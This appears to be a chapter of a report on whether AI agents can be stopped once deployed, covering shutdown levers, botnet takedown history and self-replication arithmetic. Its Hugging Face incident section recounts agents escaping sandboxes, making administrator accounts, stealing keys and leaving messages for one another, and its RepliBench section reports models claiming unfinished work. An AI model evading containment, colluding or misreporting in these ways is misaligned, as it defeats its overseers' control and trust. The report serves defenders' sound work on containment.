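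An old model can still do whatever it could do when it was new. Every model Anthropic tested after the Fable 5 order, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 from October 2025, could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5 of how to exploit a vulnerability. Only repairing the software would make this task harder for an old model, and for some dangers no such repair exists. A model that could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2030, unless vaccines or controls on materials had improved by then.

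A published model can become more useful with age. Its weights stay the same, but people write better harnesses for it and find ways to get better answers by letting it work longer on a problem. They can also train it further, and cheaper hardware lets more of them run it. If people stop using it because a more capable model is also public, the danger remains, since nobody can withdraw the new model either.

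## Four ways to stop a running agent

Nobody can withdraw Qwen3.6-27B any more, but somebody can almost always stop the bug-fixing agent that runs on it. The agent needs a machine, a network connection, accounts with other people's services and money to pay for them, and someone else can take away any of these. How well this works depends on who controls the resource, how quickly that person acts, and whether the agent or a helper can find a replacement.

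### The steps of a stop

Suppose the agent starts filling the project's code with errors, and a volunteer notices. The volunteer can see an account name but doesn't know that an AI is responsible or where it runs. The code website has the network address from which the account connects. That address belongs to the cloud company, which can look up the customer who rents the machine. Stopping any agent starts with finding it and learning who can act on it, and these two steps often take longer than all the others.

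The third step is to cut off the agent's access or shut down the machine it runs on. The website can suspend the account, the cloud company can switch off the machine, and the developer, if someone wakes them, can cancel the token and shut down the machine.

Ending the process may not stop the agent, because people who run software unattended usually have another program that restarts it after a crash. A scheduled job may also launch the harness every morning. The access token works from any computer, so a copy the agent left elsewhere would still give access to the project's code after the rented machine is gone. The fourth step is therefore to delete the scheduled jobs and restart rules, and to cancel every credential the agent could have read, including any it wasn't meant to have.

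The last step is to check the cloud bill and the machine's logs for signs that anything has resumed. The website can also record every attempt to use the cancelled token, and an attempt after the stop means that a copy of the agent, or a person who has the token, is still active.

Responders may not have time to do all this properly. Wiping the disk immediately saves time but may destroy the only record of which other machines and accounts the agent reached. Experienced responders often disconnect the machine, copy the disk, and then end the process. If the agent is deleting a customer's files, they may have to skip the copy.

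### Compute

The most complete way to stop an agent is to switch off the machine it runs on. This ends the process, empties its memory and halts whatever the harness was doing. Whoever controls the machine can do this, which means the developer or the cloud company for the bug-fixing agent, and the employer for an agent on an office computer. Someone with the right password can do it in seconds.

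An outsider has to persuade the cloud company, whose abuse team must read the complaint, check it and decide whether to cut off a paying customer. This can take hours or days. If the machine's owner refuses to switch it off, the police can seize it, provided the law allows it and they know where the machine is. Seizing it may take weeks.

Switching off a machine also stops everything else on it, and closing the developer's cloud account could take down their website. Switching off the machines that run a hosted model would have the worst side effects, so the provider cancels one customer's key instead.

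The agent or its owner can rent another machine, as long as the notes, the credentials and some money are kept somewhere the first host doesn't control. If the weights are public, they can be downloaded again. Some malicious software avoids paying rent by running on hijacked devices.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI took weeks to stop all of its agents, even though it controlled the machines they ran on. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, and they installed software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted. They exploited Artifactory to reach the internet and also used it to leave notes for one another. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

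The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team inside OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; the staff on call advise that the run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over Artifactory; they cancel the agents' credentials and rebuild it |
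| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert arrives at 12:03 UTC; responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and blocks the test from launching |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with this family of models has shut down |
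| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

The stop came late mostly because nobody with the power to order it understood what was happening. The team that saw the message board in May was not the team that handled the outage in July, and the leaders of the July response did not realize that agents in separate tests were cooperating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these missed signals in detail. The most serious was probably the one on 27 June, when the responders had already traced the activity to ExploitGym and could have ended the run.

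The repair on 5 and 6 July fixed the package store but left the agents' model in use. Responders removed an administrator account that an agent had created, and rebuilding Artifactory erased the message board. The tests then restarted with new instances, some of which used a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed. Within a day, agents had found another way out and a new way to leave messages. This was the kind of restart described in the second section, where the cause of the trouble lies in the weights, because erasing the agents' messages did not remove what the model had learned in training.

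Credentials also outlasted agents. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign its access tokens. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found key material that the earlier agents had left in readable storage and made themselves administrators again. Ending the first group's processes would not have prevented this.

Even on 19 July, the first runs were not stopped until five and a half hours after the alert. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying server and created another administrator account. Axios notes that the secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Overnight the responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had made and disabled 311 storage areas that had served as message boards. OpenAI later moved the model's weights into restricted storage.

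Hugging Face had meanwhile stopped the agents on its own machines. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it closed the security holes, removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police. It got the agents off its machines without knowing which model was behind the attack, but it could not end processes on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were active inside OpenAI's own network from 13 to 19 July.

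Satter, Seetharaman and Cai of Reuters reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that OpenAI noticed the hack only after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the story without naming any. In its own technical report, published a month later, OpenAI confirmed the order of events but disagreed on one date. Reuters' sources said the two companies first discussed the hack around 20 July, while OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

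Claim 2, that the developer cannot stop the agent, was false of these agents throughout. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this kind of arrangement singular governance, in which one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone. OpenAI could act on all of these agents but lacked a quick way to do so. It is now building tools that let responders halt every test of a given type at once. If its monitors raise a severe alarm and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity, and OpenAI is working on software that ends a test when nobody answers the alarm. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is its own judgement, made knowing what to look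 for.

### Network

Cutting the network isolates an agent without touching its machine. A cloud company can block a machine's traffic in minutes, and an internet provider can do the same to a computer in somebody's home. The effect depends on where the agent's model runs. If the agent relies on a hosted model, it stops because it can no longer call the model. If it has Qwen3.6-27B on the same machine, it can go on editing local files, but it can't publish code, send messages or collect a payment. Either way, the harness may still be running and may resume work when the connection returns, so somebody still has to end the process.

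On 20 July, OpenAI initially blocked outgoing connections from everything running in its research sandboxes, so experiments unrelated to ExploitGym also lost network access.

People sometimes suggest taking away the agent's domain name, the readable address (such as example.org) by which others find a machine. The registrar, the company that sold the name, can suspend it, but may take hours or days to decide. Computers that looked up the name recently may still reach the machine for a while after that. For an agent that runs an online shop, the suspension would be a serious loss until it bought another name, which costs about ten dollars. The bug-fixing agent would be unaffected because it has no domain name and only makes outgoing connections.

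Other networks and websites can also refuse traffic from the agent's IP address. They don't need to know who operates the agent, and they can act within minutes, but each protects only itself. The agent can get a new address by moving to another machine, and the cloud company may then assign the old one to an innocent customer. Blocking an address can also cut off many other people who share it. When Spanish internet providers blocked some addresses of the network company Cloudflare in 2025 to stop pirated football streams, they also made unrelated websites unreachable.

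### Accounts

An agent affects the outside world mostly through accounts, and the company behind each account can close it. The code website can cancel the bug-fixing agent's token in seconds. The agent can still change its own copy of the code, but nobody else receives the changes. Closing an agent's email account may also prevent it from recovering its other accounts or opening new ones, because many services send password resets and sign-up codes by email.

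An agent that runs on a hosted model needs the key to that model more than any other account, but the key is fairly easy to replace. Customers could switch to another model during the Fable 5 suspension, and anyone who already has a second provider's key can switch in minutes.

A cancelled credential does not always stop working at once. Some services check each request against a list of valid keys, so cancellation takes effect immediately. Others issue signed tokens, which a server accepts if the signature is valid and the token has not expired. To cancel one of these early, the service may have to replace the signing key, which logs out all its other users. The agents at OpenAI held a signing key, so removing their administrator accounts would not have been enough, because they could still make new credentials.

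Closing an account can also hurt its owner. If an employee lets an agent use their mailbox, the email provider can't shut out the agent without shutting out the employee. Separate accounts for agents avoid this and make it easier to see which actions the agent took.

Each company sees only its own part of the agent. The company running the code website sees the token, the email provider sees the mailbox and the model provider sees the key. Organisations that have agreed on common rules, as in a shared marketplace, can arrange in advance who tells whom. Reid and colleagues point out that the open internet has no central authority and that an organisation's controls end at its own boundary. Someone who wants to remove an agent from several services there has to convince each company separately.

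### Funding

An agent that rents its machine needs money. The card issuer, bank or cryptocurrency exchange that holds the money can block it. In some cases, the issuer of a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar, can too. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest stablecoins, can freeze the tokens at a particular address. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can freeze it that way, but an exchange can refuse to turn it into dollars.

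Blocking a card takes seconds once the issuer has decided to do it. Persuading an exchange or a stablecoin issuer usually takes evidence and often a request from the police. And the agent doesn't stop when the money does, because it can go on using whatever somebody has already paid for. The time it has left is its runway:

**runway = balance ÷ (running cost − income)**

Suppose an agent has $1,080 and rents one A100 processor at $1.50 an hour, the middle of Palisade Research's range. The machine then costs $36 a day. With no other expenses, the agent's runway depends on what it earns:

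| Income per day | Net cost per day | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $36 | 30 days |
| $18 (half the cost) | $18 | 60 days |
| $36 (the full cost) | $0 | No limit |

At $2 an hour the first figure falls to 22.5 days, and at $1 it rises to 45. Income matters more than the hourly price, since an agent that covers half its costs lasts twice as long and one that covers all of them never runs out of money. Anyone who plans to wait for the money to run out therefore has to know whether the agent has any income.

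Freezing the agent's money shortens the wait. Suppose the agent has $720 left on the tenth day, and the bank freezes all of it except the $72 already paid to the cloud company. With no income, the agent then has two days left instead of twenty. The freeze has much less effect if the agent has a second account elsewhere. People owed money from the frozen account also go unpaid, at least for a time.

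Many cloud companies bill after use, so an empty account may not stop an agent. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small news site, describes an agent set to scan a network run by hobbyists. It rented five large machines on Amazon's cloud and ran up $6,531.30 in 24 hours, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The account had no spending limit, so the agent kept spending beyond what its owner could afford. The owner asked for donations, and Amazon reduced the bill to $1,894. A hard cap on the account would have limited the spending better than the owner's lack of money did.

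The formula also doesn't help when someone else pays for the computing. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looks for language models left exposed on the internet and hijacks them for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. Because the victims pay, the agent's own running cost is close to zero and freezing its money achieves little. Each victim can still cut the agent off from one machine.

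### When the owner wants the agent running

In most of these examples the person responsible for the machine wants the agent to stop, but someone using the agent to do harm may not. In November 2026 the security company Malbear Labs described an attack on a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, the attacker left most of the work to an agent running on the model DeepSeek Flash. The attack lasted more than two weeks. The attacker chose the targets, put three machines off limits and occasionally checked in with messages as short as "Go on" and "Stop".

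The operator could have stopped this agent, so claim 3, that no one can stop it, was false here. But the operator didn't want to, which left it to others. The victims could block the agent from their own systems, with uneven results. When security software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement without being told to. If the operator was using DeepSeek Flash through a company's API, that company could have cancelled the key, although other companies can also host the model because DeepSeek publishes its weights. The operator's cloud company, internet provider and bank could also have acted.

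Anyone who could have stopped the agent would first have needed to know about it. Malbear found it during a routine search for folders left open on the internet. The operator had left the agent's working folder unprotected, with more than 70 records of its sessions inside. A more careful operator might have gone on for longer. The attack may be smaller than it looks, because much of what Malbear knows about it comes from the agent's own reports, and it is not clear that Malbear checked these with the victims.

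If an owner runs an agent at home with Qwen3.6-27B on their own graphics card, no cloud company can close their account and no model provider can cancel their key. The only running cost is electricity, so money is hardly a constraint either. The internet provider can still cut the connection, websites can close the agent's accounts, and the police can seize the computer.

Not everyone who can stop an agent is allowed to do so at any time. Companies can generally act when a customer breaks the contract, and some reserve the right to end service for other reasons. The police need legal authority, and a court in the victim's country may have no power over an owner abroad. If the owner breaks no law or contract, an outsider who dislikes the agent may have no way to make anyone stop it. That is usually how it should be, since people often run programs that others dislike.

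Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, objects to talk of agents acting on their own. In the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*, she says that even the most sophisticated agent "will sit there dormant until a human being prompts it". This fits the telecom attack well and is a good reason to look for the operator as well as the agent. Her point is less helpful for understanding what an agent does after the prompt. People at OpenAI had also given their agents an objective, but nobody there wanted them to break into Hugging Face.

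### Can an agent rent its own machines?

An agent with its owner's help can get a new machine whenever a host shuts it down. Without that help, it would have to rent one itself. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, concluded in 2024 that agents could obtain computing power without running a legitimate business. Many graphics processors around the world are privately owned, no one tracks them, and some companies that rent them out hardly check who their customers are. One participant in the discussions at the time said they had rented three machines with eight H100 processors each without showing identification.

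Critics accepted that it would be hard to keep agents from earning money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to keep them from spending it on computers, because they would have to buy from sellers, which governments can regulate. They also thought that a large operation would be detected, because more agents leave more traces. People on METR's side replied that the agents could work in many small groups. Some of them conceded that the world could cut such agents off from most processors, and said only that it would be difficult to eliminate every agent.

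Part of the disagreement depends on the size of the model. Keeping an agent from renting one A100 would mean watching many small rental companies and private sellers. A ten-trillion-parameter model might need eight to twelve machines with eight processors each. Even at the A100 price of $1.50 an hour, the 96 processors in twelve machines would cost $3,456 a day, and the $1,080 from the earlier example would run out in seven and a half hours. Such an agent would need a steady income and a supplier willing to rent out a sizeable cluster, so cutting off its payments or its compute would work better than it would against a smaller model. But open models that run on one processor are getting more capable, which supports METR's side of the argument.

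AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations from 2025, tests some of these abilities directly. It divides independent replication into four parts: getting the weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines. In one test, the agent had to open an account on a simulated version of Amazon's cloud and pass the email and text-message checks. In another, it had to pass a simple identity check with a picture of a made-up person and a matching identity card.

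The seven models tested were good at navigating the providers' websites, choosing a machine of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. Some persuaded simulated people to give them money. All failed the identity check, and they had trouble setting up an agent that would keep running. AISI concluded that the models would find it hard to use ordinary financial services without human help. That supports the critics, at least for payments by card or bank transfer, but it matters less for sellers that accept cryptocurrency and don't check identity.

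The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of them in their hardest versions. These figures could be too low, because some models noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, or claimed to have finished work they had not begun. They could also overstate how well the models would do at the whole task, because AISI tested each part separately, and an agent that can do every part on its own may still fail to combine them on the real internet.

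AISI thought its identity check result was the least likely to last, because image generators were improving quickly. In a December 2025 summary of its tests, it reported that success on its replication tasks had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent. Models were still better at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, than at staying on a machine.

The agents at OpenAI have since provided some evidence about whether agents can keep their access to a network. They created their own administrator accounts, regained internet access a day after testing resumed, and used a key that other agents had stolen six days before. But the network's owner was still supplying their computing power and launching new instances of their model, and an agent whose host had closed its account would have had neither.

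## Published code and active malware

Companies and police have decades of experience fighting criminals who run software on other people's computers, and it applies both to withdrawing an AI model and to stopping its running copies. Published source code for a malicious program resembles public weights, because anyone can save a copy, and one copy is enough to rebuild the program and launch it again. A botnet resembles a set of running instances, because it consists of processes on particular machines, each of which somebody can switch off. Defenders have often disabled botnets but have almost never managed to withdraw published code.

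### Mirai, the code and the network

Three men aged about twenty built Mirai in the summer and autumn of 2016. It took over wireless cameras, home routers and digital video recorders, more than 300,000 of them at its peak according to Gizmodo. The men used it for extortion, flooding a victim's website with traffic from thousands of devices and demanding money to stop. That autumn one of them posted the source code on a criminal forum. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*, their involvement with the original network ended then, and other criminals have used variants since. Within weeks somebody used Mirai against Dyn, a company that looked up domain names for many large websites, and Reddit and Twitter became unreachable. Gizmodo attributes this attack to a third party who had the published code.

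An owner could stop Mirai on a camera by unplugging it. The malware was stored only in the camera's memory, so a loss of power erased it. But if the owner plugged the camera back in without changing the factory password, Mirai could reinfect it within minutes.

Mirai's creators pleaded guilty in December 2017 and later avoided prison by helping the FBI with other cases, but the code stayed in use. That same month, a variant called Satori was spreading through home routers. In March 2026 the United States acted against four of the world's largest botnets, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that court documents describe all four as Mirai variants. Copies of the original code have been public on GitHub for years, labelled as research material.

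The table sets Mirai beside four other well-known cases.

| Malware | Active from | Machines | What defenders did | About a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 2016 | More than 300,000 at its peak | Prosecuted the authors | Other people were running new variants |
| Conficker | November 2008 | About 9 million in January 2009, by one estimate | Registered its control domains before the operators could | More than 7 million addresses still showed infections |
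| WannaCry | May 2017 | More than 200,000 | Registered one domain | A variant halted production at the chipmaker TSMC |
| Emotet | 2014 | 1.6 million between April 2020 and January 2021 | Seized its servers and made it delete itself | It had returned, with about 130,000 machines |
| Kimwolf | October 2025 | One to two million or more | Took down domains and servers, closed its way in, arrested a suspect | It survived in smaller pieces, with imitators |

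The machine counts are rough because defenders usually see network addresses, not devices. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by XLab, a research group at the Chinese security company Qi An Xin, describes how XLab captured one of Kimwolf's control domains and recorded 2.7 million addresses in three days in December 2025. Home connections change their addresses, so one television box may appear several times. The count also missed many boxes that were switched off or using domains XLab had not captured. XLab settled on "more than 1.8 million", based on the busiest day. US court documents, summarised by The Record, put the number at over a million. Anyone trying to disprove claim 4, that no one can stop all running copies of an agent, would have the same trouble showing that none was left.

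### How a takedown works

A program on an infected machine usually does little until it receives instructions from a command server, a computer the operator controls. It typically finds that server by looking up a domain name. A takedown breaks this connection. Investigators study samples of the malware and note which servers the infected machines contact. They then need legal authority in every country with a command server, and they try to act in all of them at once, because an operator who keeps one working server can use it to send every machine a new list of servers.

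Emotet began as a program for stealing bank logins and grew into a business that sold other criminals access to infected computers. In January 2021, police and prosecutors from eight countries took control of several hundred of its servers in a single operation. The infected machines then connected to servers that the police ran.

Redirecting domains can achieve the same result with fewer raids. A court orders the organisation that manages a domain to point it at a server run by the defenders, called a sinkhole. Infected machines keep checking in but receive no orders, and the sinkhole logs their addresses so that internet providers can warn the owners.

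Conficker, a worm that spread among Windows computers, calculated a new list of possible domains every day, and its operators needed to own only one of them to control the infected computers. Microsoft and other companies formed a working group that calculated the same lists and registered the names first. When a later version raised the number to 50,000 names a day, the group needed the cooperation of the managers of more than a hundred national domains. The group cut the operators off from most of the infected computers but didn't remove the worm. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), by Hadi Asghari and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology, found nearly a million computers still infected six years later, although the operators had long since abandoned the network. National campaigns to help owners clean their computers had no visible effect.

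WannaCry, which encrypted the files of hospitals and companies and demanded a ransom, spread without orders from anyone, with each copy searching for other machines to infect. Before doing anything else, a copy tried to reach a certain unregistered domain, and it quit if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the domain for about ten dollars on the first day, before he knew what registering it would do. New copies of that version then did no damage, but this didn't help people whose files it had already encrypted.

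Other versions appeared within days, one with a different domain and one without the check. People also used botnets based on Mirai's code to flood Hutchins's server with traffic, apparently to knock it offline and restart WannaCry. In one week of December 2018, 630,000 IP addresses still contacted the domain. The halt therefore depended on someone continuing to renew the domain and keep a server responding.

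### Cleaning other people's machines

Seizing servers and redirecting domains leaves the malware on infected devices. Removing it normally depends on the owners, who may not know they have it or, with a television box, may have no way to do so. In some cases the police have removed it for them. In 2021 they used Emotet's own update network to send out a version that deleted itself on 25 April.

The FBI needed a court's permission to do something similar with PlugX, a spying program used by hackers whom the US government links to China. In 2023 Sekoia, a French security company, bought the network address of an abandoned PlugX command server for seven dollars, and saw between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses contact it every day. This version of PlugX included a command to delete itself. French police and Sekoia worked out how to send the command safely, and the FBI tested that it affected nothing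 else on a computer. The FBI obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and announced in January 2025 that it had removed PlugX from 4,258 computers in the United States. The operation could not reach computers that stayed offline, and it did not clean the USB sticks through which this version spread, so an infected stick could reinfect a computer.

In an earlier operation, in January 2024, the U.S. government neutralized a network of hundreds of home and office routers that Russian military intelligence controlled, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*. The routers were infected with Moobot, malware descended from Mirai. The FBI deleted Moobot and also changed the routers' settings to block outside access, because routers that still had their factory passwords could otherwise have been broken into again.

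A takedown that doesn't clean the machines leaves a large number of processes running with nothing to do.

 

### Why networks come back

After Emotet was removed from a million machines, the people who wrote it still had the code. In November 2021, computers infected with TrickBot, another gang's malware, began installing a rebuilt version of Emotet. By the following March, the American network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, far fewer than before the takedown. Although the takedown did not last, Emotet's customers had needed another supplier for ten months.

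Lumen's researchers also noticed the return of JDY. They had first seen it in late 2023 as a cluster within KV-botnet, a larger network that the United States disrupted that winter. Paganini (2026), in *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks*, reports that JDY is again scanning small routers and other devices around the world, with a particular focus on American military networks.

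In other cases the infection starts in the factory. On 2 November 2026 Google announced that it had dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes that secretly rented out their owners' internet connections. Google blames the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong and has cut ties with it. The journalist Brian Krebs (2026) reports in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that Google used legal action to take down the domains and servers that controlled the boxes. Zorz (2026) explains in *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* that the malware is part of the firmware, the built-in software that starts a device, which makes it hard for an owner to remove. If anyone regained control of a working command channel, they could use the boxes again.

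Operators also depend on ordinary accounts. When Google acted with the FBI against the proxy company NetNut in July 2026, it disabled Google accounts that the company used to control infected devices. A code website or an email provider could disable an agent's accounts in the same way.

### Networks without a central server

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a list of some of the others and passes orders and updates to them, so there is no command server to seize. If the police remove a thousand machines, the rest can still reach one another.

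Sality ran this way for most of its 23 years. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports that it infected more than 11 million devices over that time. Markovic (2026), in *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet's 23-year run*, reports over 15,000 machines, which is probably closer to its size at the end. Europol, the European Union's police agency, dates the work against it to 2017, and the takedown came on 31 August 2026.

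The security company CrowdStrike used the infected machines' lists of other machines to trick the botnet into permanently cutting off its own members, so the operator could no longer see them. CrowdStrike calls the botnet irrecoverable, but it has a commercial interest in saying so, and it is too early to know what will remain after a year. The malware is still on the machines, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infections, is working with internet providers to find them.

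Later versions of Conficker used a peer-to-peer channel as well as domains. In April 2009 its operators used that channel to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on some machines, despite the working group's efforts to keep them from controlling the domains.

### Kimwolf

Kimwolf's operators kept central servers but changed how infected machines find them. The botnet grew out of Aisuru, an older network of cameras and routers, and spread mainly among cheap Android television boxes. It reached them through residential proxy services, which rent out home internet connections, so it could infect devices that a home router would normally shield.

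Unknown parties took down its control domains at least three times by mid-December 2025. XLab's timeline shows that each takedown had only a brief effect. One domain went down on 4 December, and two days later XLab found a new version with six new ones. Another went down on 10 December, and on 12 December the operators began storing their server's address in a record on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger shared by thousands of computers. No registrar can suspend such a record. XLab's daily count of machines fell from 1.83 million to about 200,000, but this is weak evidence that the botnet shrank, because the operators had moved machines to servers that XLab could not observe. In February 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the American company Palo Alto Networks, found a version with a further backup route.

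The blockchain record only gives the server's location, so defenders could still target the servers, the operators and the weaknesses that let the malware in. On 2 January the start-up Synthient disclosed the weakness Kimwolf was using to spread. On 19 March American investigators seized domains and virtual servers belonging to the botnets Kimwolf, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices. Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators at the same time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. In May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man from Ottawa, whom American prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. He had earlier denied being the person behind the online name linked to it.

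By November, according to Krebs, Kimwolf had broken into much smaller pieces whose attacks network operators could manage far more easily. He credits much of this to Synthient, whose research led dozens of proxy companies to repair their networks. Losing their domains had set Kimwolf's operators back by days, but the repairs cut off their supply of new machines. By then, though, other people had copied the idea. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) describes several newer botnets that spread in much the same way and compete for the same devices.

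### Tornado Cash, where the code is also the service

Mirai's source code does nothing until somebody builds the program and runs it. On a blockchain, publishing a program can also put it into operation. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, and the computers that maintain the blockchain run it whenever a user pays the fee. Its developers may keep the power to change it or switch it off, or give that power up.

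The developers of Tornado Cash gave up control of its contracts in 2020. The contracts pool many people's cryptocurrency deposits, so outsiders can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. Some people use them for privacy and others to hide stolen money. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it. The project's website went offline, GitHub temporarily removed its code, and Circle froze the dollar tokens held in the contracts. Many of the companies that help assemble new Ethereum blocks also began leaving out Tornado Cash transactions. Use fell sharply, but the contracts kept working, and a transaction still went through as soon as one block producer accepted it.

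Courts in the Netherlands and New York convicted two of the developers, but neither man could have turned the contracts off. A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the contracts, because contracts that nobody can control are not anybody's property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Claims 1 and 3 are therefore both close to true for Tornado Cash. Stopping it would require stopping Ethereum or getting nearly everyone who maintains Ethereum to cooperate. An AI agent can't currently run this way, because running even a small language model inside a smart contract would be prohibitively expensive. An agent could keep its money in a contract, where no bank could freeze it, but its weights would still need a GPU that somebody owns.

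### Where the comparison fails for AI

According to the Czech site Volný, Anthropic's researchers based their estimate of how large a network of self-copying AI might become on Kimwolf. The comparison is reasonable for hardware, since the same unprotected boxes could host either. The software would differ in ways that mostly make a defender's work harder, though each new copy of the AI would have to bring gigabytes of weights.

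Antivirus software can delete any file that matches Kimwolf, which infects televisions, and networks can block its servers, because malware has few lawful users. A copy of Qwen3.6-27B on an office computer may be used by a criminal's agent or by an accountant, and the file is identical in both cases. Deleting every match would also take the model from thousands of people who use it lawfully.

Cobalt Strike is a closer parallel than Mirai. Security firms buy this program to test their customers' defences with simulated attacks, and criminals use pirated copies. In June 2024 an international police operation reported 690 network addresses to their hosting companies, which took down 593 within days. The police targeted only unlicensed copies. Open weights under an Apache licence can't be separated this way, because the licence covers everybody who downloads the file. Defenders would have to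 judge an agent by its behaviour, which takes longer than matching a file and goes wrong more often.

A bigger difference is that an agent running its own model needs no command server, so it keeps working when someone cuts it off from its operator. Conficker's million abandoned machines were mostly harmless, but a million abandoned agents would keep following their instructions. WannaCry is the closest of the five cases because it also spread without orders. Defenders contained it quickly because of a check its author had built in. Without that check, they would have had to repair or disconnect vulnerable computers one by one.

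A provider can cut off an agent that uses a hosted model without finding the agent's machine, but it can't do this to an agent that has its own weights. Agents that divide work among themselves need a way to exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did through Artifactory. Defenders can search for that channel and close it, but each agent with its own model can still carry on alone.

An agent may also get around a defence that its makers did not foresee. Mirai tried a fixed list of passwords, so changing the password was enough to keep it out until somebody wrote a new version. Kimwolf's operators took about two days to respond to each takedown in December, and an arrest can end that kind of work. An agent can do some of this work without a person, as the one in the European telecom attack did when it replaced a blocked tool. Volný also mentions an academic worm from June 2026 that builds its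 attack to suit each environment as it runs, although the researchers tested it only on an isolated network.

Adapting doesn't help an agent once the owner of its machine has shut the machine down. It may even help defenders, because an agent that reacts to what it reads can also react to text they plant for it. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), Dario Pasquini and two colleagues placed such text in decoy systems and disrupted attacking agents in more than 95 per cent of their trials. The agents ran on 2024 models, and nobody had prepared them for planted text, so the rate against a current agent could be much lower.

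## Agents that copy themselves

Shutting down a machine stops the agent running on it, but the agent may already have copied itself to another machine. Even after the last copy is gone, anyone who has the weights can start a new one. To eliminate such an agent, people have to remove copies faster than new ones appear, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how fast that is.

### Copies, removals and fresh starts

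Suppose that each running copy sets up b new copies a day on average, and that owners, companies and police between them remove a fraction d of the running copies each day. Suppose also that people, or agents running elsewhere, launch s fresh copies a day from public weights. If N copies are running, then

**change in N per day = s + (b − d) × N**

If b is larger than d, the number grows until the agents run out of machines they can use. If d is larger, the number settles around the level at which gains and losses cancel out:

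**average N = s ÷ (d − b)**

A copy lasts 1/d days on average and takes 1/b days on average to make another. Copying alone can therefore keep the number of copies growing only if the average copy lasts longer than it takes to make another.

Nobody has measured these rates for a self-copying agent on the open internet, so the figures here are illustrative. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double in a matter of days, which could mean seven. With no removals, a seven-day doubling time means that b is about 0.1 (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by 7). Each copy then makes a new one about every ten days, so defenders have to remove copies within about ten days on average to stop the growth.

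Suppose defenders take five days on average to remove a copy, so d is 0.2, and somebody launches a new copy every ten days, so s is 0.1. The average number running is then 0.1 ÷ (0.2 − 0.1), which is one. Counting copies gives the same answer. Each launched copy makes an average of half a copy before defenders remove it, that half makes a quarter, and so on, for a total of two copies per launch. Each copy lasts five days, so a launch produces ten days of running time. With one launch every ten days, an average of one copy is running.

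If copies appear and disappear at random and one is running on average, none is running about half the time, and five or more are running about 3 per cent of the time.

| b | d | s | Number running in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | Doubles about every 7 days |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Doubles about every 14 days |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.1 | About 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | About 1 |
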